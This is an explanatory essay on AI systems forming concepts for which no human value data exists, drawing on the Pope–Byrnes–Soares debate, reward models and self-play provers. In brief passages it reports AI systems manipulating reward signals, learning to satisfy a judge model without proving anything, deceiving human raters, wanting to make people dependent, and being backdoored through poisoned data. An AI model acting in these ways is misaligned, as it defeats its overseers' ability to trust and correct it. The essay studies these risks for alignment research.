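# AI research that creates concepts no human has valued

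## What it means for a concept to have no human value data

AI developers try to make their systems act on human values by drawing on human judgements, such as ratings, choices, laws, and a large amount of writing that praises some things and condemns others. All of these judgements concern things people had already noticed. An AI system that does its own research may develop concepts nobody has used before, and it may then face choices on which no human has ever held a view. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, disagree about how likely this is and how much harm it could do.

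Suppose an AI research system is studying a disease that doctors call by a single name. It finds that the patients fall into two groups that no doctor has told apart, and it has to recommend one of two treatment programmes. Each would help ten thousand people, of the same ages and with the same symptoms, by the same amount. The programmes differ only in which group they would help. The system can't use medical guidelines or anything patients or judges have written to choose between them, because all of these concern the undivided disease. The division may be unimportant, in which case the system could toss a coin, or people who understood it might care about it as much as they care about the difference between sleep and coma. The system has no human judgements it could use to find out which is true.

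A machine-learning program has already found a new way to group patients with multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages nerves in the brain and spinal cord. Doctors diagnose one of three types according to the pattern of symptoms, and the diagnosis guides treatment, as the MS Society explains in *Researchers use AI to describe two biological subtypes of MS* (2025). A team at University College London led by Arman Eshaghi gave the program brain scans and blood measurements from 189 patients, without telling it what groups to look for. The program grouped them by the order in which the damage appeared. In one group, a protein released by damaged nerves rose early in the blood; in the other, parts of the brain shrank first and the protein rose later. Patients in the early group had about 2.4 times the risk of new lesions, according to *Combined magnetic resonance imaging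 and serum analysis reveals distinct multiple sclerosis types* (2025). Humans chose the measurements, so the program was not an autonomous researcher. But the grouping was new, and nobody could have had an opinion beforehand about which group should get a scarce drug first.

### World models, concepts and value data

A world model is a system's internal description of what exists and how it behaves, which the system uses to predict the effects of an action. A chess program's world model covers pieces, squares and the likely course of a game. A language model's world model covers most of what people write about, though in a less organized way.

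A concept is a reusable unit of a world model that groups cases together and helps with prediction or action. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept similarly, as a "unit of knowledge", and gives the example of a beak, which someone who understands what a beak is can use to identify birds. Usefulness matters because a sorting algorithm will produce groups whether or not they correspond to anything. *Multi-Omics and Liquid Biopsy Integration for Precision Stratification of Breast Cancer*, a review of cancer research, warns that a cluster is only a candidate subtype until other researchers find it again in separate patients and connect it with outcomes that matter. The two types of multiple sclerosis pass part of this test, since they predicted faster growth of lesions among patients on whom the program had not trained. However, the disease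 stages that the program also worked out correlated only weakly with disability in the same patients (0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match). In 2021, the same team's tool, working from scans alone, had divided the disease into three types instead of two.

A machine-only concept is one that a machine uses and humans do not have. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) proposes that a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this test, a concept's status can change over time. The smartphone was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people who lived 100,000 years ago probably had ideas about hunting that no one now understands. The two types of multiple sclerosis stopped being machine-only concepts once the researchers had read the output.

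Value data means human judgements, labels, choices or writings that show how good or bad something is. Language models are now trained on it in two main ways. A model first learns to predict a vast body of text, and so picks up what people tend to admire and deplore. Developers then correct the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they preferred. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes principles, has the model revise its own texts to fit them, and trains it on the revisions. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that current models get their values and goals much more from training data than from their architecture. According to Pope, training a model to act in a certain way in a certain situation mainly makes similar actions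 more likely in similar situations.

The system's conclusions then depend heavily on which cases it treats as similar. While it has one category for the disease, it can easily extend a thousand judgements about past patients to the next patient. Once it splits the category in two, those judgements fit more than one rule. The system might conclude that people want relief for both types equally, or that they want relief for whichever type made up most of the cases they judged. More judgements of the same kind will not decide between these rules. Here, a concept has no value data when no human judgement distinguishes cases that fall under it from cases that do not. General judgements about suffering or fairness may still be relevant, but how far they apply is disputed.

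### When a goal loses its terms

A system can also have good value data whose terms no longer refer to anything. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent, meaning anything that acts to achieve a goal, whose programmers have taught it classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the motion of atoms, so the programmers write the goal as a statement about how atoms move. The agent then learns quantum physics. In its new world model, atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries, and the model may not include them at all. The agent still has the same written goal but can no longer work out which states of the world satisfy it.

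De Blanc calls a world model an "ontology", and an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to a world model it no longer believes. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, gives the loss of religious faith as a human example. The believer's aims made sense within a religious picture of the world, and a person who stops believing in that picture has to rebuild them.

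Programmers could avoid the crisis by never letting the agent change its world model, but such an agent would not be very capable. They could also define the goal by the agent's inputs, such as by telling it to maximise a reward signal, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever physics the agent believes. De Blanc also rejects this, because the signal only stands in for what people want, such as a room at the right temperature, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. The remaining option is refitting values, which means working out what the existing values imply for the changed world model. De Blanc sketches an automatic way to do this by translating a goal from one model to another.

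The difficulty arises with everyday concepts as well as those of quantum physics. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent whose goal is that John Smith be healthy. If the agent builds its own world model from experience, it has to find parts of that model that correspond to John Smith and to his health, and it may find neither. Whoever writes such a goal assumes that the agent will learn to represent both.

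The temperature agent's goal refers to something that is no longer in its world model. The disease researcher has the opposite problem, because its world model has gained a distinction that its values don't cover. This problem is harder to notice, since the researcher's instructions still make sense and it can keep applying the word "disease" as before.

### Four grades of novelty

New discoveries differ in how far they lie from anything people have judged. Four grades cover the range.

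| Grade | What the system has found | Value data |
|---|---|---|
| One | A new instance of a concept that people already name | Plentiful, because judgements of the concept cover the instance |
| Two | A new concept that existing words can define | None at first, but people can supply it once they hear the definition |
| Three | A concept that people can learn only through long exposure | Thin, because few people will ever be able to judge it |
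| Four | A concept that people cannot learn | Cannot exist |

A deadly virus that nobody has yet made belongs in grade one, because people can judge many things they cannot build. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, Steven Byrnes (2025) says that he does not know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one.

The two types of multiple sclerosis are in grade two. A nurse could understand the definition in a minute and say whether patients with the early type should come first, probably by applying an older principle such as treating the fastest-moving illness soonest. The problem is timing, because a system might form thousands of such concepts and act on them before asking anyone. It would then have no human judgements about them, even though each would have been easy to get.

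An example of grade three comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions, with no verbal definitions. In one position, most players would continue attacking on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side. The grandmasters got better at finding such moves, but all four had won world championship titles, and a lifetime of chess had prepared them to learn the concepts. Relying on so few experts does no harm in chess, because the rules determine who has won. In medicine or economics, a developer might need ten thousand ratings of outcomes, and could not get them if only a handful of specialists understood those outcomes. The specialists' values might also not be typical of everyone else's.

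The line between grades two and three is a matter of practice rather than principle, and better teaching could move it. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary language, but the description could be long and cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. This length matters for value data because few raters will work through a book-length definition before comparing two outcomes, and those who do may still have no sense of what the thing is like.

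Some cases are hard to place. Neural networks can tell men's eyes from women's in photographs of the retina, scoring 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* notes that clinicians were not aware of any distinct difference. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, researchers scored about 0.78 in young adults using only features that eye doctors can name, such as the angles of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. The studies looked at different groups of people, so the gap is only a rough measure of what remains unnamed. The visual cue for sex has no name, and it might turn out to be a long list of ordinary measurements or something that takes years to learn to see. Similarly, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that a general pattern people don't yet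 understand lay behind a famous move in the board game Go, the 37th in a 2016 game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol.

Nobody can give an example of grade four because, as Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), any option a human could describe would be within human conception. Conitzer instead uses an analogy in which humans who serve the interests of ants find that a fungus is killing the ants. The humans could develop a drug against it, but the ants could neither approve nor forbid the drug because they have no notion of infection. They might still register that fewer ants were dying. Similarly, people could judge the effects of an incomprehensible discovery that they recognised, such as deaths or pain, but not its other effects. The grade assumes human brains roughly as they are now, since people who enhanced their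 minds might learn more.

### The dispute

The argument began with a worry about speed, which Nate Soares (2022) raised in *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares expects that an AI system will at some point start to work well far outside its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn". Soares reasons that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about accurate thinking, while nothing pulls its goals as strongly towards what its developers intended. Soares treats human evolution as a precedent, since natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet they invented contraception once they could reason well enough.

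Pope replies that evolution gives no reason to expect a system's abilities to broaden suddenly unless its training data broadens to match. Pope adds that if humans provide that data, they can provide values with it. Byrnes answers that a system doing research makes its own data by generating ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them. Its discoveries then change the situations it faces, which Byrnes calls a self-generated distribution shift.

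Pope and Byrnes hold two different views in this exchange, and Conitzer adds a third, that even a perfectly obedient system, with people available to answer its questions, would make some discoveries that no human could judge. The three views differ on three questions that evidence can at least partly settle. The first is whether AI systems have in fact created new concepts by themselves, without new data from humans. The second is whether people can learn a machine's concepts well enough to judge them, which determines how many discoveries fall in the third and fourth grades. The third is whether the values people already hold extend to concepts that came later. If they do, a system could often work out what people would want without asking, as the nurse did with the two types of multiple sclerosis.

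## The view that new abilities require new data, and that values come with it

Soares treats the leap in human abilities as a precedent for AI. People went from stone tools to the moon in a very short time by evolution's standards, though their brains had changed little. Pope thinks this happened because people gained far more to learn from, rather than through better reasoning alone. The cause matters because if better reasoning was enough, an AI system might make a similar jump and form concepts in many fields before anyone had judged them.

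### Why human abilities leapt

Pope argues that in most species, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. The next generation gets only its genes, which natural selection has changed very slightly. Brains learned quickly before culture existed, but culture lets humans pass on part of what they learn, so knowledge accumulates and each generation starts with better material than the last.

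Pope roughly estimates the difference. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. He also assumes that only 1/10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture. That leaves about 120,000 updates per generation, which makes culture roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution. These inputs are guesses, and the estimate counts a brain update as equal to a step of evolution, although Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. But even if culture kept only one ten-millionth of what people learned, it would still be about 120 times faster.

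According to Pope, AI developers have no such loss to repair. They spend most of their computing power on training one large model, which they keep, rather than training millions of small learners for a lifetime each, deleting them all and then adjusting a shared blueprint once. To recreate the human situation, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process with an objective that left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Researchers have tried training on two levels, but at far smaller ratios. One method used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner level, and later work got about the same performance with almost all of the inner computing removed.

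Pope explains the breadth of human ability in the same way, arguing that people became good at many things because science and teaching kept widening the range of things they could learn from. He therefore expects an AI system's generality to grow only with its training data.

### Objections from the history of culture

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and the win prompted the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit to reply in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. Kulveit denies that other animals lose everything they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which would let it copy a great deal. Kulveit asks why, if passing on learning is so useful and common,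 a huge gain from doing more of it would have remained unused.

Pope answered in the comments that the animals already pass on as much as they have the capacity to, so each generation of monkeys gets the same head start from its parents, whereas each generation of humans gets a bigger one. Kulveit was not persuaded. He thinks the monkeys could copy much more than they do, so something other than capacity must be holding them back.

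Kulveit suggests that culture is a separate search process, which runs across many brains and continues after they die. It found fire, symbolic language and trade. To show why this matters, he imagines a string of 128 bits that would let any human ancestor who repeated it cast a spell and become 50% fitter. The string would fit into 16 typed characters, so any ape could have passed it on. Nothing would happen until one of them stumbled on it, and then abilities would jump with almost no new data. Kulveit claims only that nobody knows enough to rule out that human abilities jumped in this way, and he is just as sceptical of people who use human evolution to confidently predict sudden jumps in AI.

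In reply, Pope made a weaker claim: a large unused resource was necessary for the human leap, even if other things were necessary too, and AI training has no resource of that size. Kulveit objected that this is harder to refute but also says less, since it is unclear what counts as a resource. (He asks whether the energy stored in wood would.)

He also doubts that AI training is so efficient. GPT-4, the leading model of the time, did not retain what a user explained to it in one chat when the user opened another. This looks a lot like Pope's animal that dies with its learning. By Pope's reasoning, a system that could keep and pool what its many copies worked out might gain a great deal.

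Pope argues that if we understand why human abilities leapt, and the same cause is absent from AI, we can learn nothing about AI from evolution. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagrees. He argues that if civilisation had developed smoothly over millions of years and people had mostly tried to spread their genes, we would surely be less worried about AI, so the history that actually happened must be some evidence. He is right, but if Pope has the cause right, that evidence is weak. Kulveit's objection is therefore the more serious of the two.

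### How values could come with the data

Even if Pope is right about evolution, he still has to explain why data that makes a system more able would help humans supply values. His fullest answer is in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. To improve at a task, a system needs some way to tell better attempts from worse ones. The rules of chess and Go provide one, so a program can play against itself, train on the better games and become far better than any human. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than humans can because scientists had already measured a vast number of them. Nobody has data like this for designing molecular machines, and experiments are slow.

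Pope concludes that the limits on human supervision are also limits on learning. Without evidence of which designs work, people cannot check an AI system's plans, and the system cannot learn to make good ones. If experiments provide that evidence, people can examine them too. For example, a supervisor might see which past experiments a model looked up while writing a plan.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that a learner can also get better at learning, as people did when they worked out how to do science. Pope agreed that AI systems will eventually learn more from the same data than people can, but said they will still need data from the relevant field. For example, the invention of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, did not show anyone how to build molecular machines.

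In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, an October 2023 debate with Pope, Liron Shapira offers a harder case. A future model proposes inserting a string of DNA into an organism. The supervisor approves it because it looks harmless, and two days later everyone is dead. Pope asks in reply where the model learned to do this. He expects any such skill to come from data that marked some actions as good and others as bad, in a way that humans could at least partly read.

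The two then argued about how far reasoning can go beyond data, using Einstein's theory of special relativity as the test. Shapira thinks that Einstein took a few constraints and reasoned his way to something new. Pope thinks that Einstein needed to know a lot about what physical laws tend to look like, and that most useful intellectual work stays much closer to its data than his did. He added that even if Shapira were right, a system that generalised further from its data would also generalise further from human feedback. (Pope said in the same debate that he thought alignment was "basically solved", while admitting that some unknowns could prove him wrong.)

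This argument supports the claim about abilities better than the claim about values. The data that trains a system shows which attempts succeed, and people may also value success, as in Pope's example of writing a moving poem. In other cases, the data can show success without showing what people should value. The scans and blood tests in the multiple sclerosis study revealed the two groups, but not which group should be treated first. People still have to make that judgement, although the new data gives them an opportunity to do so.

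### Pope's concessions

Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast. In one of the two routes he describes, AI systems contribute to AI research. He thinks alignment methods would mostly keep working, because they have kept working as human researchers improved AI. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent capability advances, such as better ways of choosing a model's size, and doesn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the methods. He makes an exception for methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. He also says researchers should measure how much the advances interfere with the methods instead of trusting his guess.

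On the other route, AI systems look for new training data that would make them more capable. To improve at bioengineering, a system might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists do. Pope considers this route riskier because a system that keeps choosing its own data could drift away from values that people find acceptable, as each choice influences the next. He still thinks the risks are manageable. Models already train on an enormous mixture of internet text, so he infers that few subsets of data can catastrophically damage their alignment. One reader replied that attackers can use a small amount of training data to plant a backdoor in a model. Pope is less sure about the long run, when developers repeatedly train new models on the outputs of older ones.

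He also expects that AI systems can improve their data only so far without running new experiments, and he thinks it will be difficult for them to become competent in a new field without data from that field. Byrnes disputes this, and AI results since 2023 test it.

But even if the limit held, it would not protect human values, because humans need not be the ones who collect the new data that Pope's argument requires. A system with its own automated laboratory could run all the experiments he asks for. It could enter a new field, sort what it found into useful categories, and act on them before any person had looked at them. Humans could still inspect the data, which would help somewhat, but the speed that makes this route dangerous would also leave them less time to do so.

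Mowshowitz argues that both routes resemble the culture that Pope holds responsible for the human leap. He compares AI systems improving AI research to people working out how to teach one another, and AI systems choosing their own training data to what parents and schools do for children. Pope also sees a likeness but expects a smaller jump, because neither route would suddenly release a learning process many times faster than the one before it. Mowshowitz doubts this, arguing that once a system can do a human researcher's work, developers could run many fast copies of it, which might speed up research by orders of magnitude.

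Mowshowitz also points out that Pope's eight alignment methods have been tried only on models of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about much more capable ones. Pope says that people today value different things than their ancestors did because each person is a new learner, trained on new experiences. Mowshowitz replies that, if so, the values of future AI systems will depend on the details of their training data, which is not reassuring when those systems are choosing the data.

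### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

Pope's argument still depends on people, or a system that has learned from them, being able to judge outcomes in a field they have not mastered. Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that this judging is the easy part. Soares expects a system's abilities to extend to new situations better than its alignment does, and Millidge expects the reverse. Pope makes the same point in the AXRP interview, saying that everybody knows molecular machines should not take people apart, even though nobody knows which twenty proteins to start with to build them.

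The most technical of Millidge's five reasons concerns reward models, which developers train to predict how highly people would rate an answer. A reward model is often just a small layer on top of a much larger language model, and it works even though developers put little effort into it. This suggests that once a model has learned to represent the world, judging what it represents is fairly simple.

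Millidge also draws on computer science, where checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. He adds that young children know what they want well before they can get it, even in new situations, and that adults are far better at criticising outcomes than at producing them. In his view, most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or not being able to achieve it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Finally, he argues that a system can assume something is bad and avoid it when unsure whether it is good, but has no equally easy fallback when unsure how to do something.

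Some of these reasons are weaker when the concept is new. Take the reward model. In its simplest form it gives each internal feature of the language model a weight and adds up the results:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here r is the predicted rating, each h is a feature, such as how much pain an outcome involves, and each w is a weight that training sets to match human ratings. Suppose the system discovers a new feature, such as the division between two types of a disease. If people rated cases of both types but could not tell them apart, training will tend to give the new feature a weight near zero, and the system will treat the types as equally important. If all the rated cases were of one type, the ratings do not determine the weight at all. The small layer works well because it relies on concepts that the larger model and the human raters share.

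Caution has a similar problem. Assuming that an unknown outcome is bad makes sense when the system can refuse to act without doing much harm. But the disease researcher has to recommend one of two programmes, both of which involve the new division, and refusing would leave ten thousand people without treatment. In Millidge's observation about human problems, one of the two main causes is that people don't know what they want, and a new concept can put them in that position.

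Millidge acknowledges that someone still has to decide which values to give an AI system, and that he does not fully understand how to instil them. He adds that a system that optimises directly against a reward model may find outcomes that the reward model wrongly scores highly, especially if the system can represent much more than the reward model can.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a different objection. It argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps a model keep acting intelligently in new situations more than it helps the model keep acting well. On this view, confusion about what its supervisors want isn't the main danger, since a model could judge outcomes as well as Millidge hopes and still not act on its judgements. That would be a serious failure, but it could happen with familiar concepts as easily as with new ones.

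### Valuing a new concept through its effects

Millidge's argument suggests that a system can deal with a concept nobody has named by working out what the concept does to things people already care about. Byrnes's super-plague is the clearest example. People already don't want a virus to kill everyone, so they don't need an opinion on its genetic sequence or on some new principle that makes it spread.

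This can be written as a calculation of expected value:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The system calculates the value of an action, V(a), by multiplying the probability that the action will lead to each possible outcome, P(o | a), by how good that outcome would be, U(o), and summing over all outcomes. The outcomes are things people have already judged, such as deaths, pain and disability. A new concept changes P by improving the system's predictions, but it does not change U, so the system needs no new value data, however strange the concept is.

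For example, suppose a drug halves the risk of new lesions in both types of multiple sclerosis, and the two groups of patients are the same size. The early group has 2.4 times the risk of the other, so if 10 patients in the other group would have developed new lesions without the drug, about 24 in the early group would have. The drug would spare about 12 patients in the early group and 5 in the other. Anyone who wants to prevent as many cases as possible should therefore give it to the early group first, although nobody had an opinion about the groups before the program found them.

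The method depends on correct predictions, which makes Shapira's string of DNA a problem for it. Everyone knew that mass death was bad, but the supervisor did not know that the string would cause it. Asking people for more value data would not have helped, but better experiments might have. Pope's argument that humans can inspect the system's data is most useful here.

The method fails when the new concept changes which effects count as worth caring about, because it then changes U as well as P. The disease researcher's two programmes are equal in every effect that people have learned to value, so the calculation rates them equally. If people would care about the division once they understood it, that rating is wrong, and no improvement in the system's predictions will reveal the mistake.

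Suppose a system studying insects finds a process in their nervous systems that has some of the properties of pain but not others. It can predict how often a new pesticide would trigger the process, but before it can add up the harm, it has to know whether the process counts as pain or as something else that matters. People made their judgements about pain without this process in mind.

So the method can handle many discoveries, probably including most in medicine and engineering, where people want the results and do not much care how they come about. It can also mislead, because a system that leaves an important effect out of U will still rank its options, and the ranking will look as definite as a correct one.

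### Correcting values as the system changes

In *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), Millidge discusses what happens to an AI system's values during recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which the system repeatedly helps to make itself more capable. He now says that developers will almost certainly fail if they try to set the right values at the start and hope they last. He compares this to sending a rocket to Mars by aiming it perfectly at launch. Real spacecraft get there by measuring how far they are off course and correcting it.

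Millidge proposes doing the same with AI. Developers would start with a reasonably well-aligned model, test it after each round of improvement and retrain it if its values had drifted. He notes that long delays can make a system impossible to control, but developers could avoid them by pausing the AI between rounds. If each round took weeks or months, people could take part in the checks. This is consistent with his earlier essay, which was about whether a system can judge outcomes, but it means he no longer relies on good initial values to keep a system aligned through everything it later learns.

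Regular pauses would help with concepts that people can understand once someone explains them. The system could report the new division of the disease, and doctors and patients could say whether it mattered before anyone chose a treatment programme. However, Millidge's method also requires developers to define a target and measure how far the system has moved from it. When a discovery makes people unsure what they should care about, the target is also in doubt, and a test written before the discovery would not cover the new concept. The developers would have to notice every such concept the system had formed since the last pause, find people who could judge it and revise the target.

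## The view that a system doing research makes its own data and concepts

Pope expects an AI system's abilities to broaden only when its training data does, which would give people a chance to supply values at the same time. Byrnes thinks a system can improve without new data from outside. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out with more and better mathematics than they took in. He calls this autonomous learning and argues that an AI system capable of it would keep reaching ideas and options that its developers never considered when they trained it.

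### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes divides progress into three ingredients: generating new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them so that later ideas build on earlier ones. Evolution and science both have all three. In evolution, mutation produces variants, the ones that work better survive, and new mutations add to the old. In science, researchers propose theories, discard most of them, and teach the rest to students, who build on them.

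Byrnes thinks Pope's explanation of the human leap covers only how people generate and pass on ideas. A system with only these abilities might keep up with human knowledge and even add to it, as long as a person picked out the good ideas. Without that person, nonsense would pile up, much as misleading AI-generated pictures have filled image searches. But if a system could also select good ideas and accumulate them, Byrnes sees no limit to how far it could go beyond human knowledge.

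Selection can rely on an external check, a source of correct verdicts outside the learner, such as the rules of a game or the result of an experiment. It can also rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, which is judging whether an idea makes sense by its plausibility, elegance and fit with what one already knows. Most research uses both, but evolution has only external checks and the locked-in mathematicians have only discernment. The people who built modern mathematics also had only discernment, because they had no software for checking proofs.

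Pope's condition is that a learner must be able to tell its better attempts from its worse ones. Byrnes adds that this discernment improves with practice, even when nobody marks the answers. One of his examples is Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow and clumsy beside other mathematicians but had such a good sense of which ideas were right that he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics.

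Discernment is also why Byrnes doesn't think experiments set the pace of discovery. If they did, people could tell how far an AI system had moved beyond human knowledge from how many datasets it had gathered and how much computing power its training had used, an idea he calls "complete nonsense". Some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement, and the evidence they need often already exists in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

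Byrnes considers the objection that fields without external checks, such as moral philosophy and economics, have hardly progressed in fifty years. He thinks this is partly true but greatly overstated. One commenter offered religion as a harder case, because the best predictor of a person's religion is the one they were born into, which leaves little for discernment to explain. Mathematics is also an easier case than moral philosophy, because mathematicians can check one another's proofs line by line without software, and a bad proof usually fails at a particular line. The flaws in a bad theory of justice may never be that clear.

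### How computation becomes training data

AI developers have made the most progress where an external check exists. AlphaZero learned chess from a simulator that could always recognise checkmate, which gave it unlimited correct feedback. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned this way.

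At each point in a proof, AlphaProof chooses the next step based on the facts it has already proved and its goal. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the reward is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if not. Training then adjusts the system's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so that it takes successful steps more often.

The developers of another prover, which *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes, have a language model write whole proofs. Lean accepts or rejects each one, and the verdict becomes the reward. A common way to turn such verdicts into weight updates is to have the model attempt the same statement several times and compare each attempt with the average. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

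Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Here rᵢ is the reward for one attempt, r̄ is the average reward for the group, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose two of eight proofs pass. The average reward is 0.25, so Aᵢ is 0.75 for each proof that passed and −0.25 for each that failed. Training makes the model more likely to write proofs like the two that passed and less likely to write ones like the other six. If all eight fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing. Leanabell's developers therefore kept only the statements that their model could prove in one to four of eight attempts.

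After the update, the model may occasionally prove a statement that it had always failed to prove before, and that statement becomes useful for the next round. People supplied the checker, the starting model and the statements, but no human wrote the proofs that the model is now learning from.

People don't have to write all the statements a system practises on. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that translating problems into Lean by hand is very slow, so AlphaProof's developers trained a language model to do it, and AlphaProof practised on about 80 million problems. When a problem was especially hard, AlphaProof trained on variants of it. It solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one.

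In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model sets its own tasks and then solves them. It earns rewards for correct solutions and also for setting tasks that are difficult but still possible to learn from. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to long tasks, such as those that involve several apps, and uses no training tasks, demonstrations or reward labels from people. When the model wrote each task in one go, the trained system scored about 59, 5, 29 and 17 on four measures. When the model explored the environment while setting tasks and also used subtasks, the scores rose to 84, 43, 60 and 39. (These language models had already learned from human text, so they did not start from nothing. AlphaZero used no human games at all.)

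It may seem odd that computation alone can teach a system anything. The rules of chess are short, and standard information theory implies that applying fixed rules cannot add meaningful information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve this by considering a learner with limited computing power. Such a learner looks for a model P that makes the total description of its data, x, as short as possible:

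L = |P| + log₂(1/P(x))

The first term is the length of the model in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to record what the model fails to predict. The model, P, has to run within the learner's time limit. The length of the best model, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity, measures how much structure the learner has found. A learner with unlimited time could work out everything about chess from the rules, but one with limited time does better by storing patterns. It can find more patterns by playing more games.

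So in a field where results can be checked, a system can make its own training data by running for longer. Pope had already accepted this for chess and Go. He and Byrnes disagree about how much of science and ordinary life resembles those games.

### Fields without a checker

Byrnes lists law, macroeconomics, military strategy and running a business among the fields where nothing can judge answers perfectly. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability", because the success of recent training methods has depended heavily on tasks with objective answers. Developers can hope that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest. Byrnes reports that early reasoning models improved on new science and mathematics problems, though he had heard that they got slightly worse at poetry. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* still described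 models as barely trying on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check.

One alternative is to train a second model as the judge. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a system that was first rewarded for correct final answers. Since a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, the developers then had another model grade the whole proof. This reward is closer to what they wanted, but it takes more compute and is easier to exploit, because the system can learn to satisfy the judge without proving anything. Such a judge is a crude substitute for discernment, and the system trained on its grades picks up its mistakes.

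Even a perfect checker does not guarantee that knowledge will keep accumulating. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses epiplexity to measure how much a model can learn from tasks that another model sets. In preliminary experiments, stronger task-setters generally produced more learnable data, but improving the task-setter alone could leave the solver with less to learn from, so the two have to improve together. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that no public model had all three ingredients of progress to any significant degree, and more recent AI research has tested that judgment.

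### Why reality corrects beliefs but not values

Byrnes argues that if a system does acquire all three ingredients, its abilities will survive the changes it brings about, because generating and selecting ideas works in any orderly world. The scientific method was as useful in 17th-century physics as it is in biotechnology today. He sees no reason to expect the system's values to survive as well, because nothing shows that an outcome is good the way an experiment shows that a theory is true.

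Eliezer Yudkowsky had made this argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Yudkowsky wrote that "reality hits back" when a system's wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions, but not when its goals fit its training and differ from what people want elsewhere. He added that many different sets of goals are internally consistent, so a system can't find the right one just by thinking more carefully. Later that year, Soares based his prediction of a sharp left turn on the same contrast.

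*Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* gives two examples. In the first, flawed training data has taught a model that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. When the model later uses such an answer in code that simulates a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model traces the error and corrects it. In the second, training was supposed to make a model kind but has also given it a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but no simulation fails because of it, and whether the model tries to remove it depends on its other desires.

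People can object, and a model might want to have the values its developers intended, but the developers would first have to instil that wish and make it outweigh the model's other wishes. Human ratings are also less reliable than checking a proof in Lean because, as MIRI notes in its list, a system can get a high rating by deceiving the raters.

This argument is in some tension with Byrnes's praise of discernment. If people can make progress in moral philosophy without an external check, a system with excellent discernment might find better values in the same way. Yudkowsky's point about consistency is the best answer. Careful thought can expose values that contradict each other, but it may still leave several sets of values that are each consistent. The disease researcher, for example, could consistently favour either group of patients or treat them as equal.

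The asymmetry therefore concerns what happens without human effort. It implies that someone has to keep correcting a system's values, not that people cannot correct them.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He replaces it with a story about Ev, a minor god who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to pass on their genes, so she gives them brains that learn and a set of drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests her design in Africa, makes some adjustments, then leaves and comes back in 2025.

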